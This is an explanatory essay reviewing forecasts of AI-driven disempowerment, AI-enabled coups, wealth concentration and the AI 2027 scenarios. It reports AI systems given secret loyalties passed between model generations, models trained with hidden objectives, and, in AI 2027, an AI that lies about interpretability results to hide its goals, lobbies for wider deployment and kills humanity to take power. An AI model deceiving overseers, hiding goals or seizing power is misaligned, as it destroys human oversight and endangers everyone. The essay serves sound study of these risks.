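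Companies would have reason to replace workers with AI systems, which don't get tired, are easy to copy, and require no minimum wage or social security contributions. People would also stop training for jobs that they expected AI to take, which would make the remaining workers less competitive. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not refute their argument.

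Many economists would answer that there is always something useful for people to do. Even if machines are better at everything, their advantage is larger at some tasks than at others, so both sides can gain from trade. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, discussed this objection with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He accepted that people might remain employable at some wage in principle, but thought employing them could be more trouble than it was worth. Companies wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and adults might come to seem just as unreliable compared with machines. Wiblin added that machines might eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person.

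People could also live off the profits of AI systems they own. Duvenaud thought this would help, but he considered ownership a more fragile protection than it seems. The English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet as he understood it, they missed out on most of the new wealth and ended up slightly poorer. Shares in AI companies would also be unequally distributed, and people who lost theirs would have no wages to fall back on, so the result might be an oligarchy, whether or not an elite had planned it.

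The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that destroyed the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he describes as having rejected both violence and sex. AI systems can also create and spread ideas, so an idea could flourish even if it was disastrous for every human who believed it.

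Kulveit and colleagues see a harmless early case in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and those posts entered the training data for later models. Models from other companies now fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a pattern can persist because machines reproduce it easily. But people were also essential, since Sydney spread because they found it fascinating.

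States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers might refuse an order, and officials can use their judgement when a rule would be cruel. AI systems that replaced the officials might write laws so complicated that citizens could not understand them without help from another AI.

### A state that no longer depends on taxing workers

To illustrate the tax part of the argument, suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on what workers earn and spend. If it oppresses people so badly that they do only half as much work, it loses $40 billion, or 40% of its budget. It also has a financial reason to educate them. If $10 billion spent on schools eventually produces $15 billion in extra taxes from better-paid workers, the government gains $5 billion.

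AI companies then take over most of the economy. The government's revenue rises to $300 billion, but only $15 billion now comes from workers. If they did half as much work, the government would lose $7.5 billion, or only 2.5% of its budget. If the return on education falls in proportion to workers' taxes, spending $10 billion on schools brings back less than $3 billion. The government may keep the schools open and hold fair elections because its leaders believe in them, but it no longer loses much if they stop believing. A rival country that spends the same money on AI or weapons may also grow stronger.

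Voters might demand a basic income, paid for by taxing the AI companies. This would prevent poverty, but it would also make citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the state has to compensate for the economy's failure to serve people while under the same pressures itself. Duvenaud expects politics to become more unstable. He thinks that if the basic income is people's only source of money, they can get ahead only by campaigning for larger payments, and governments will look for ways to escape the constant pressure.

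The real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states are less accountable to their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Duvenaud thinks Saudi Arabia may be the closest present-day comparison. Relatives of the many princes have comfortable jobs that involve little real work, but they have very little room for political action.

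The evidence from these countries supports the claim that governments give people less say when they need those people less. It gives much weaker support to the claim that governments would let people starve, since the Saudi jobs he describes are comfortable. Oil states still rely on human soldiers and officials, so they don't show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

### How losses spread, and why obedient AI may not stop them

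Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions' influence over each other, which people usually expect to keep them in check, can also cause harm. States regulate companies and public opinion restrains states, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes. Companies that replaced their workers with AI could likewise use their growing wealth to lobby against labour protections and persuade the public that the change was good.

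Attempts to correct one institution can weaken another. If people ask the government to protect them from AI-generated propaganda, the government gains power over what they read. If voters instead get more direct control over the government, anyone who can manipulate public opinion gains more control too. Every remedy relies on some institution that still serves people, and all of these institutions face similar pressure to replace people with AI.

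Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is enough to preserve human influence. An obedient AI would still help a company reduce its staff and a police force predict protests. Duvenaud gives the example of online videos. Viewers regret wasting time on clickbait, and its makers know what they are doing, but anyone who makes long educational videos instead gets fewer views. Giving every producer a perfectly loyal AI would not change that incentive and might make the clickbait more effective.

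Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, goes further and imagines an AGI that acts in the best interests of humanity. It makes better decisions than people do about their jobs, their relationships and even their votes, so ignoring its advice becomes irrational. People gradually lose the ability to think critically and decide for themselves. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't look after their own interests.

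Krook's argument depends on the premise that no reward could adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. A reader who rejects that premise may see the society he describes as well run rather than as an existential threat. The premise also creates a difficulty for his scenario, because if autonomy is that valuable, an AGI that really acted in people's best interests would presumably help them keep it, for example by refusing to make some of their decisions.

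### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that gradual disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". People need land, energy and raw materials to live, and the paper suggests that AI systems could use these resources more profitably, driving up prices until people could no longer afford them. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. Because the loss of influence would be global and permanent, no country would be able to reverse it.

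Duvenaud expects a long and pleasant period before any of this happens. People might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy kept doubling. The danger would come when land, energy or some other basic resource became scarce. A small group of people might then occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds, and the rest of society might consider this "criminally decadent". He sees a precedent in property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses larger than they need.

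Wiblin objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the resources in space, so AI systems could leave much of it to humans while giving up very little. Duvenaud replied that somebody would have to be able to promise this on everyone's behalf. A city with one government can protect the forest next to it and the monkeys that live there, he said, but if nobody is in charge, the person who lives beside the last bit of forest has a strong incentive to take it. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep a small income forever.

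The step from losing influence to extinction is the weakest part of the case. The loss of influence follows from incentives that companies and governments already have, but extinction also requires that no powerful person, government or AI system will spend even a small fraction of an enormous fortune on keeping people alive. A forecaster could easily accept that humans would lose influence without accepting that they would die out.

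Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of eventual disempowerment "substantial" but don't give their own probability. The only estimate they report is Critch's 50% for extinction by industrial dehumanization, which they quote in their review of earlier work, so their paper doesn't independently support that number. They trace the basic idea to 2002, when Bostrom described a future in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values. They added a detailed explanation of how it could happen.

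### Whether good advice would be enough

Duvenaud says the biggest reason for hope is that if everyone has a loyal and highly intelligent AI adviser, people should be able to see the danger coming and organise against it. A reader of Critch's 2024 numbers similarly argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, so the harder problem may be agreeing that the danger is real and deciding what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a gradual process would leave plenty of time.

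Duvenaud doubts that knowing about the problem is enough to prevent it. People could see the First World War coming, he says, and some of their efforts to prevent it made it more likely. Everyone can also see companies become more bureaucratic as they age, yet it keeps happening. Neither example closely matches a gradual loss of human influence. People facing a slow decline would have longer to correct their mistakes than governments did in 1914, and bureaucracy rarely does enough damage to justify drastic action. Nobody in either case had advisers much better than humans at forecasting and negotiation.

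The paper's better reason for pessimism is that a country that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence gives up some of the economic benefits. If other countries don't do the same, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. Everyone could fully understand the problem and still find it too expensive to act alone. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and tracking measures such as labour's share of GDP. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because people will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them.

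Duvenaud's other reply is that ordinary people may not get loyal advisers. Everyone agrees that AI should not help terrorists build bombs, but a government could extend that restriction to hate speech, and then to organising an effective protest. Officials would have AI systems that did whatever they said, while everyone else had "hobbled civilian versions". This is plausible, but if officials deliberately withhold AI from citizens to protect their own position, the result is closer to power concentration than to a decline that nobody intended.

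Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose their connection to the state while it automates the military, and then some group seizes power quickly, perhaps in a coup. That outcome would be hard to attribute to a single cause. But he and his co-authors wanted to show that people could lose control even without such a seizure.

In Duvenaud's account, human influence would decline as AI improved, but AI would also make agreements easier to reach and enforce. If reliable agreements came early enough, people could use them to secure a permanent share of the world's resources; otherwise, AI systems would make the agreements without humans. Duvenaud says it isn't at all clear whether better coordination or stronger competition will prevail in the long run. This is a more modest position than saying that aligned AI wouldn't help, and it gives forecasters a useful question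 to debate, which is whether AI will make binding international agreements possible before people lose their bargaining power.

### The missing resistance

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He considers this unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers organised in 2023 to demand protection from AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were.

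People may also react before AI has done much harm. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will soon replace everyone could lead to strict laws or violent conflict long before AI is able to. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected breakthrough become strong enough to change how people develop and govern AI, which might prevent the breakthrough from happening.

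Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so AI will probably affect these societies at different speeds and in different ways. Opinions within each country could also diverge. Some people will become attached to AI companions or depend on the industry for income, while others will feel that AI is taking away their freedom. He imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

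Resistance gets little attention in both scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues discuss it mainly to suggest that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it. But Jedlička goes too far in saying that the two papers consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but argues that they become harder as the damage accumulates. Kulveit and colleagues examine redistribution, regulation and stronger democracy, and explain how each could backfire. They disagree with Jedlička mainly about whether efforts to correct the problem would succeed.

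His historical examples do not settle that disagreement. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers had some leverage in 2023 because studios still needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, while employers and armies still depended on human workers. Similarly, the EU's labour protections will last only if Europe can afford them while competing with countries that have none.

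Jedlička gives no probabilities. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment and warns that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. A forecaster who finds him persuasive should lower her estimate for a smooth, unopposed decline, but not necessarily her total. If people fight back, some of that probability moves to futures in which they succeed, and some to war or to a government that uses AI to crush them.

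## 2025: the case that people could use AI to seize power

Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their leverage over governments even if nobody set out to take it. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Others described how a few people could end up ruling through wealth and influence alone.

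### Why rulers have needed so many people

A dictator depends on officials, soldiers and workers to collect taxes, run courts and guard prisons. They may refuse to help if he asks for something bad enough, or may support a rival who treats them better. Rob Wiblin quoted the common saying "no person rules alone" when he interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours in 2025.

Coups also depend on cooperation, although very few people may actively plot them. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, according to Hadshar's profile of power concentration for 80,000 Hours. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how such small groups can succeed. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so most try to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore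 occupy important buildings, take over the radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers who preferred the old government conclude that everyone else has accepted the new one, so they accept it too.

The trick works only if the rest of the army believes the announcement. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect each other to defend the constitution, so a general who even hinted at a coup would alarm his colleagues. Of the more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, very few took place in such countries. Plotters can also lose power after they take it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back, because it couldn't run the country without help from the rest of society.

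An elected leader can seize power more slowly through an executive coup, weakening the courts and the legislature until nothing constrains him. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez came to power, and within about two decades it was an authoritarian state. But such a leader still has to keep a large coalition together, and his supporters usually want a reason to back him other than his own ambition.

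If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a ruler would no longer need to persuade them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI far beyond that of April 2025: systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning political strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 a company could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each was as efficient as a human brain. Strikes and protests would lose much of their force against a ruler with that many AI workers, and he could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him to power.

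### How a plotter could do without supporters

The report identifies three developments that would make such a coup easier: AI workforces that openly obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

Military robots that openly obey a president might look respectable. He could argue that they should obey the commander-in-chief because guns and tanks can't refuse orders either. If war seemed close, he could add that there was no time for elaborate legal safeguards. In one of the report's examples, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never makes clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Davidson isn't confident that US law as written would forbid a robot army loyal to the president, although he thinks such an army would clearly go against the intention of the Constitution.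 With that army, the president could ignore the courts and send drones to clear away protesters. He might never have to shoot anyone, because his opponents would realise they couldn't stop him.

The natural remedy is to build AI that refuses illegal orders, but it is hard to specify what it should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI may not know enough to judge. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the opposite worry that AI might enforce the law too well. The United States exists because of an illegal rebellion, and an army that always upheld existing law would have crushed it. Davidson agreed this was a problem, because anyone who automates an army also decides in advance which side it will take in a crisis.

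According to the report, the people most likely to create secret loyalties are leaders of AI companies, especially if AI systems have replaced most of their researchers. Few people would then be able to notice anything wrong, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty to the next, until governments and armies were using systems without knowing whom those systems served. By 2025 researchers had already trained models with hidden objectives, although these were crude and easy to detect. It isn't clear whether detection will stay easy. Auditors will have better tools in future, but Hadshar points out that they may not get enough access to a company's systems, or may have to rely on much weaker AI than the company has.

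Exclusive access matters because people with equally good AI could keep each other in check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to become less equal. Training the best models is becoming so expensive that fewer companies can afford it, and a government might merge the remaining ones into a single national project. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months could pull far ahead of its rivals. Its executives might keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves, perhaps citing safety. Davidson estimates an executive who diverted 1% of such a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million talented people working out how to seize power.

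Each of these developments makes the others more likely. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey him without question could order them to make future systems secretly loyal, and his exclusive access to the best AI would make it harder for outsiders to find out. A president could ask a superhuman adviser how to get obedient systems into the army. Secretly loyal systems could also give bad advice to their master's opponents. But a coup might not need all of them. Davidson thinks a president could succeed with an openly loyal robot army alone, because the plan is so obvious that he wouldn't need a brilliant adviser. Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the government or army.

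Competition between AI companies would make a coup harder. Davidson thought just two independent developers would provide much of the protection, because each could inspect the other's systems for secret loyalties. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot while the other company's AI could switch it off. Wiblin suggested that ordinary politicians would be better protected too, since they could ask last year's AI models about threats to democracy. Davidson replied that models six or twelve months old might be far behind if progress was very fast, and that politicians might not bother to ask or might not believe the answer.

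Competition between AI companies is a better defence against a power grab by a company's boss than against one by a president. Two rival companies have good reason to expose each other's plots, but a president can demand obedient AI systems from both. Davidson thinks a handful of separate companies could be in quite a weak position to refuse.

### Presidents, chief executives and the rest of the world

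A president trying to seize power already has authority over the army and can pursue his plan in the open, but he has to gain control of AI that other people are building. A chief executive controls the AI from the start but needs secrecy because he has no legal claim to the army. He could never be sure that a better test wouldn't expose the AI's hidden loyalty years later. Davidson adds that a real automated army would consist of hundreds of different AI systems and machines, and that it might be very hard to make them all obey one company while military contractors were checking the designs.

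Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over its country. Such a company would need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and would usually have to conspire with several competitors. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would not need to conspire with competitors. The closest precedents he can think of are the "banana republics", poor countries where a rich American fruit company could arrange a coup to protect its business.

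Wiblin also doubted that modern politicians and business leaders would want to stage a coup. Davidson doesn't expect them to plan one from the start. He imagines someone who seeks a little more influence at every step, always for what seems like a good reason, until a superhuman AI adviser offers a nearly foolproof plan for a coup. Large groups can be drawn into wrongdoing in a similar way. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them. But that fraud eventually came to light, and a would-be dictator has to worry about discovery much more than a car company does.

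Davidson thinks the danger is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, where the ruler has already removed most of the obstacles and could use AI to make his position permanent. But he focuses on the United States because it leads in AI, and a dictator there might go on to dominate the world. To show how, he cites Carl Shulman's comparison with the British Empire, whose share of the world economy rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, largely because Britain industrialised first. The United States already has about 25%. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would reach about 73%.

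Hadshar's profile explains why that might not happen. A country trying to outgrow all the others would have to give up some benefits of trade and keep its technology from spreading abroad. It would also set a dangerous precedent, because a faction within the country could later do the same to everyone else. A coup in Washington could therefore be terrible without leading to permanent rule over the world.

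### The comparison with misaligned takeover

When Davidson presented the report online, he described the two kinds of takeover as nearly the same story.

| Step | Misaligned takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

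The comparison is useful because anyone who believes that superhuman AI could defeat a modern state has to accept that it could do so on a person's orders. It doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely, since the second step differs. An AI's makers would be trying to prevent misalignment, while a small group could gain control simply because companies and governments have bosses. But a misaligned AI that seeks power will presumably take it when it can, whereas a person who could seize power may decide not to.

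Davidson also points out that an AI system can't run for president, so the gradual route that Chávez took is mainly open to humans. Secret loyalties should be easier to produce than hidden goals that arise by accident, because skilled people would be working on them deliberately. On the other hand, if one company's AI is misaligned, its competitors' systems may be misaligned for the same reasons, and all of them might cooperate. Two companies are much less likely to have systems secretly loyal to the same person, so having several AI companies is more reassuring about coups than about misaligned takeover.

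Davidson considers coups and misaligned takeover comparable in importance. On AXRP, he ranked coups second to misaligned takeover and ahead of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, reasoning that plenty of powerful people want more power but very few people want to kill everyone. He also said that additional work on coups would be more valuable than additional work on misaligned takeover, because so few people were working on coups. That could be true even if a misaligned takeover were several times more likely than a coup.

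His interest in coups also comes partly from his optimism about alignment. He told 80,000 Hours that he thought AI would most likely turn out to be easy to align, with small hiccups, and that this had made him relatively more interested in people seizing power. He thinks earlier researchers paid little attention to the subject because they expected alignment to be very hard and assumed that rule by AI would be much worse than rule by a human. They may also have wanted to avoid arguing about which particular politicians and executives were dangerous.

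### Whether a coup needs aligned AI

Davidson argues that even if alignment fails, a person could use AI to seize power before misaligned AI takes over, because the AI only has to seem aligned. A president might believe that his robots were loyal, use them to overthrow the constitution, and rule for some time before they removed him. The coup would make a misaligned takeover more likely by giving the AI an army that cautious officials might have withheld. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has similarly compared AI to the conquistadors, who helped local groups in the Americas defeat their rivals and then took power from all of them.

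Filan hoped that fear of misalignment would deter plotters. He said the head of an AI company already has a very comfortable life and might not risk it if there were even a one-in-twenty chance that the AI had plans of its own. Davidson doubted this, because a company willing to sell its AI to the army had presumably accepted that risk already, and training the AI to be loyal to the company's head wouldn't obviously increase it. But he conceded that a plotter might need to rush his AI into the army ahead of competitors, and that anyone who took misalignment seriously would hesitate to do this.

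The deterrent depends on what people believe about alignment, whether or not they are right. Davidson therefore thinks that solving alignment would make coups more likely mainly because many people would then know it had been solved.

### Davidson's 10%

The report gives no probability. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that any number would be made up, but that he wasn't confident enough to put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States below 1%. Wiblin's guess was a fair bit higher. Davidson discussed the subject again in July 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*. The Cognitive Revolution carried the same conversation as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which reports his estimate as 10% over the next 30 years.

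He repeated the 10% figure for the United States on AXRP in August, calling it "very made up", and said that his probability of AI takeover was about the same. He thought some of the necessary conditions were fairly likely, namely that only a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that their chief executives would face few effective checks, and that most of these executives would want at least a little more power. He thought it less likely that someone would be willing to do something outrageous, such as ordering a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. Two doubtful steps with a 40% chance each have a 16% chance of both happening, which he treated as roughly in the range of 10%.

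While explaining this, Davidson wondered whether his answer should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or a president. If his 10% covered only one of these and the other had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one successful coup would be 19%. His estimate is therefore best read as a sign that he takes the danger about as seriously as misaligned takeover.

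Even if both figures were exactly 10%, they might not contribute equally to the risk of existential catastrophe. A coup in the United States would count only if it led to a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If, for illustration, half of such coups had that result, coups would contribute 5%. Davidson also didn't say that his figure assumed no misaligned takeover, so a reader can't compare it directly with the AI Futures Project's conditional guesses.

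He still thinks a coup probably won't happen. Power is widely distributed today, and almost everyone who has some of it would lose it to a dictator. Employees don't want their boss to take over the company's AI, and generals and members of Congress don't want a company to take over the country. If they see the danger in time, they can insist on safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the right measures, including inspections for secret loyalties and military AI from several suppliers, could make the risk very low.

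### Oligarchy without a coup

Hadshar's profile goes beyond the coup report by adding two other ways for a few people to gain control. They could become so rich that governments no longer constrain them, or other people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. The experts she spoke to disagreed about which of these dynamics matters most, and she expects them to work together.

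In her fictional example, a US company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. The government fears that China will catch up, so it places all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president tries to block a merger between Apex and its main competitor, the council's economic models predict disaster and the idea is quietly dropped. Voters who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it, because the same two companies made the advisers. By 2035 the executives could seize power openly but don't need to.

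The story involves some plotting, because its AI systems secretly favour Apex. But most of the steps are ordinary, such as supplying software to the government or winning approval for a merger. A forecaster who counted only coups would miss the episode, even though by the end a few executives decide nearly everything that matters.

The economic part of the argument had attracted attention a few months before the coup report. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, who publishes as L Rudolf L, disputed the common belief that money will stop mattering once AI can do everything. By capital he meant factories, data centres and software as well as the money to pay for them. Today an ambitious company or government needs capable people and has to offer them something in return. If AI can replace those people, their employer can spend the money on data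 centres instead. People who already have capital would be able to do more with it, while talented people who started with none would have little to sell.

Laine later complained that many readers had taken this as an essay about inequality between people. He was more concerned that society as a whole would have less reason to care about humans, as Kulveit and colleagues argued a month after his essay, and less potential to change. Adam Smith could rely on the butcher's self-interest for his dinner, but people whose labour AI had replaced would have to rely on benevolence.

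A modified version of the essay became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series by Luke Drago and Laine. The name refers to the "resource curse" of oil-rich rentier states. Drago and Laine rely on much the same incentives as Kulveit and colleagues but pay more attention to the states and companies that would still be powerful. Hadshar uses their argument to explain how an election could become a formality. Governments that got most of their revenue from AI companies would try to please those companies, and events might move so fast between elections that voters had little influence. Drago put the chance of AGI within twenty years above 90%. He also expected societies to be locked into the outcome one to five years after such systems became widely available, but that forecast assumes the incentives will work as he describes.

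Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcast host, took the economic argument much further at the end of 2025 in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They started from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns. They argued that if machines do all the work, inequality will probably keep growing until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of their essay, adds that fewer technology companies now sell shares to the public, which makes it harder for ordinary people to invest in them.

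People who do own shares might not keep them. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a scenario in which some of the nobles had made the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that the others lost their property through legal procedures. Small investors might lose their shares in a similar way if they couldn't understand the contracts that richer people's AI systems had written.

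None of these essays shows that great wealth must turn into unchecked power. One reader of Laine's essay expected AI to split up existing fortunes, because once AI makes most things cheap, the most valuable assets will be those that are still scarce, which today's rich may not own. This is a reasonable objection to Laine's claim that the same people will stay on top, though it leaves room for a new oligarchy. Governments could also redistribute the gains, and *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for doing so. How much these proposals would help depends on whether voters can still make a government adopt one, which Drago and Laine doubt.

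Hadshar gives other reasons why power might stay distributed. Automated research may not give any company a runaway lead, and competition may give everyone access to good AI. Some concentration could also reduce other dangers, since a single developer would have no rivals to beat and could take more time over safety, and fewer people would be able to build terrible weapons. But if everyone expects only one winner, they could compete more recklessly than they otherwise would. She concludes that extreme power concentration is likely enough to be very concerning, but she doesn't estimate its probability.

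### Whether human rule would be worse

Before the coup report, Davidson wrote an essay titled *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Many researchers had assumed that AI takeover would be worse. He told 80,000 Hours that they expected a misaligned AI to have completely alien values, so the future would contain nothing of worth even if people survived. They thought a human dictator could satisfy every selfish wish and still have nearly the whole universe left, some of which he might put to good use.

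Davidson thinks this is too simple, because people who seize power are unusually likely to be narcissistic, sadistic or psychopathic. Even a randomly chosen dictator would be worse than shared power, he argues, since selfish people who have to agree on common rules tend to settle on fairly decent ones. People who share power can also trade. If one person cares about nature on Earth and another about what happens to distant stars, both can have almost everything they want, but a dictator can ignore whichever goal he doesn't share.

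These are good reasons to prefer democracy to dictatorship, but they don't establish that a dictator would be worse than a misaligned AI. That depends on the AI's goals. An AI indifferent to people might kill them all while pursuing something else, but it wouldn't aim to make them suffer, as a sadistic dictator might. The AI would compare more favorably if it had picked up some human values in training. Someone who expects it to care about nothing of value will still prefer almost any human dictator.

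There are also arguments that a dictator might not be so bad. Hadshar mentions that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to torture or censor his opponents, and that AI might produce enough wealth for everyone to live in comfort if he allowed it. She doesn't find these arguments especially compelling. One reader of her work was more optimistic, arguing that people soon run out of things to buy for themselves and that even slight generosity from someone who owned a galaxy would do a lot of good. Another replied that most people today do very little for distant strangers, and that those who do more are unlikely to end up in power. A reader of Davidson's essay questioned the choice itself, since the future might belong to a large group of humans, or to many people and AI systems that respected each other's property.

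Davidson says that work on preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people do it. One reader thought the same number could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AI takeover destroys all of the future's value, while a human takeover destroys 10% of it but rules out an AI takeover. If the chance of an AI takeover is 30%, the expected loss is 30% without a coup and 10% with one. On these assumptions, a coup would be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%.

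The weak point is the assumption that a coup would make misaligned AI less dangerous, when the plotter might be handing power to it. Another participant replied that if the AI does leave the plotter in charge, alignment was probably going well, and humanity might have avoided both kinds of takeover without him. Davidson agreed that anyone working against coups should watch for effects on the risk of AI takeover, but he expects most safeguards, such as better security and inspections for hidden goals, to reduce both risks.

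How bad a human takeover would be does not directly affect how likely it is, and published estimates usually report only the likelihood. Someone could give human and AI takeover a 10% chance each, treat them as separate events, and consider human takeover a tenth as bad. Human takeover would then make up half of her total probability of takeover but only one eleventh of the expected harm. If Davidson persuaded her that the two were equally bad, its share of the harm would rise to half, but her probabilities would not change.

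## 2025 and 2026: scenario forecasts with separate endings

The coup report and the work on gradual disempowerment each focused on one kind of danger. Other forecasters covered several dangers in a single branching scenario, in which events follow one path until a decision and then continue in two or more ways. The decision determines which dangers come true. This format helps readers see how avoiding one catastrophe might lead to another, but they can easily mistake the branches for estimates of how likely each outcome is.

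### AI 2027 and its two endings

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the best-known example, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. They started from the present day and repeatedly asked what would happen next, writing one period after another until they reached an ending. They weren't aiming for a particular ending, and they scrapped the draft and started over many times before they had a story they found plausible, in which everyone dies. They then wrote a second continuation from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful way things could end.

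Both versions follow OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals its best model in early 2027 and stays a few months behind. OpenBrain's systems improve so fast that people no longer understand them well, and the systems develop their own goals and begin plotting to gain power. Researchers then discover that the AI has been lying about the results of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. They suspect its motive is to keep the finished research from exposing its real goals. The news leaks and causes an outcry. OpenBrain must either keep going or return to a less capable model, and the company leaders and defence officials who decide would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

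In the race ending, development continues. The AI does extremely well on tests, so the government deploys it throughout the military and among policymakers to stay ahead of China. The AI uses the rivalry to argue for wider deployment. Once it has enough robots to manage without people, it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone, then sends out probes to colonise space.

In the slowdown ending, the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. The combined team switches to a design that lets it follow the AI's reasoning and catch misalignment as it emerges. The team eventually builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that is aligned to an oversight committee of OpenBrain leaders and government officials. The AI's excellent advice gives the committee members power over everyone else, and they happen to use it fairly well.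 They release the AI to the public, which brings rapid growth, and make a deal with China's superintelligence, which is misaligned but weaker and cooperates in return for resources in deep space.

The forecasters did not consider the committee's rule a safe outcome. The AI Futures Project's summary on the *AI 2027* website warns that a small group in this position could rely on loyal AI to stay in power and ignore the law, the public and even its former allies. Six months later, the forecasters called the extreme consolidation of power a "less-than-desirable component" of the ending. By July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Luisa Rodriguez was introducing the same scenario as a prediction of either human extinction or irreversible concentration of power, which presented the second ending as a bad outcome too.

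Kokotajlo and colleagues reached the race ending by following what seemed plausible at each step, but they wrote the slowdown ending because it was more hopeful, so the two endings are not equally likely forecasts. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes the race ending as what the team expects to happen and the slowdown as a "hail mary pass" that shows a good outcome is possible in theory. In its account of its tabletop exercises, the AI Futures Project explains that the team considers April 2027, which comes before both endings, the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments would consider extreme moves after that.

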